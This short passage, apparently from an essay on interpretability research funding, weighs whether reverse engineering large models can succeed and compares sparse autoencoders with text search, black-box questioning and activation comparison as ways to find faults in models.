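Funding decisions depend on whether that gap can close. Hendrycks and Hiscott think funders should assume it won't. Google DeepMind's team treats complete reverse engineering as one bet among several. The sceptical participant in the dialogue compares support for the field to industrial policy, in which a government subsidises an industry that looks promising but is not yet competitive. On this view, bottom-up research doesn't have to beat prompting and probes today, but researchers should still run the comparison and judge the approach by the final result.

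The case for funding autoencoders is partly separate from the goal of reverse-engineering large models, because autoencoders can suggest hypotheses about headlines or retrained models even if that goal is never met. The alternatives for this purpose are text search, black-box questioning and direct comparisons of activations, and a funder can compare how many real faults each method finds for the same money.
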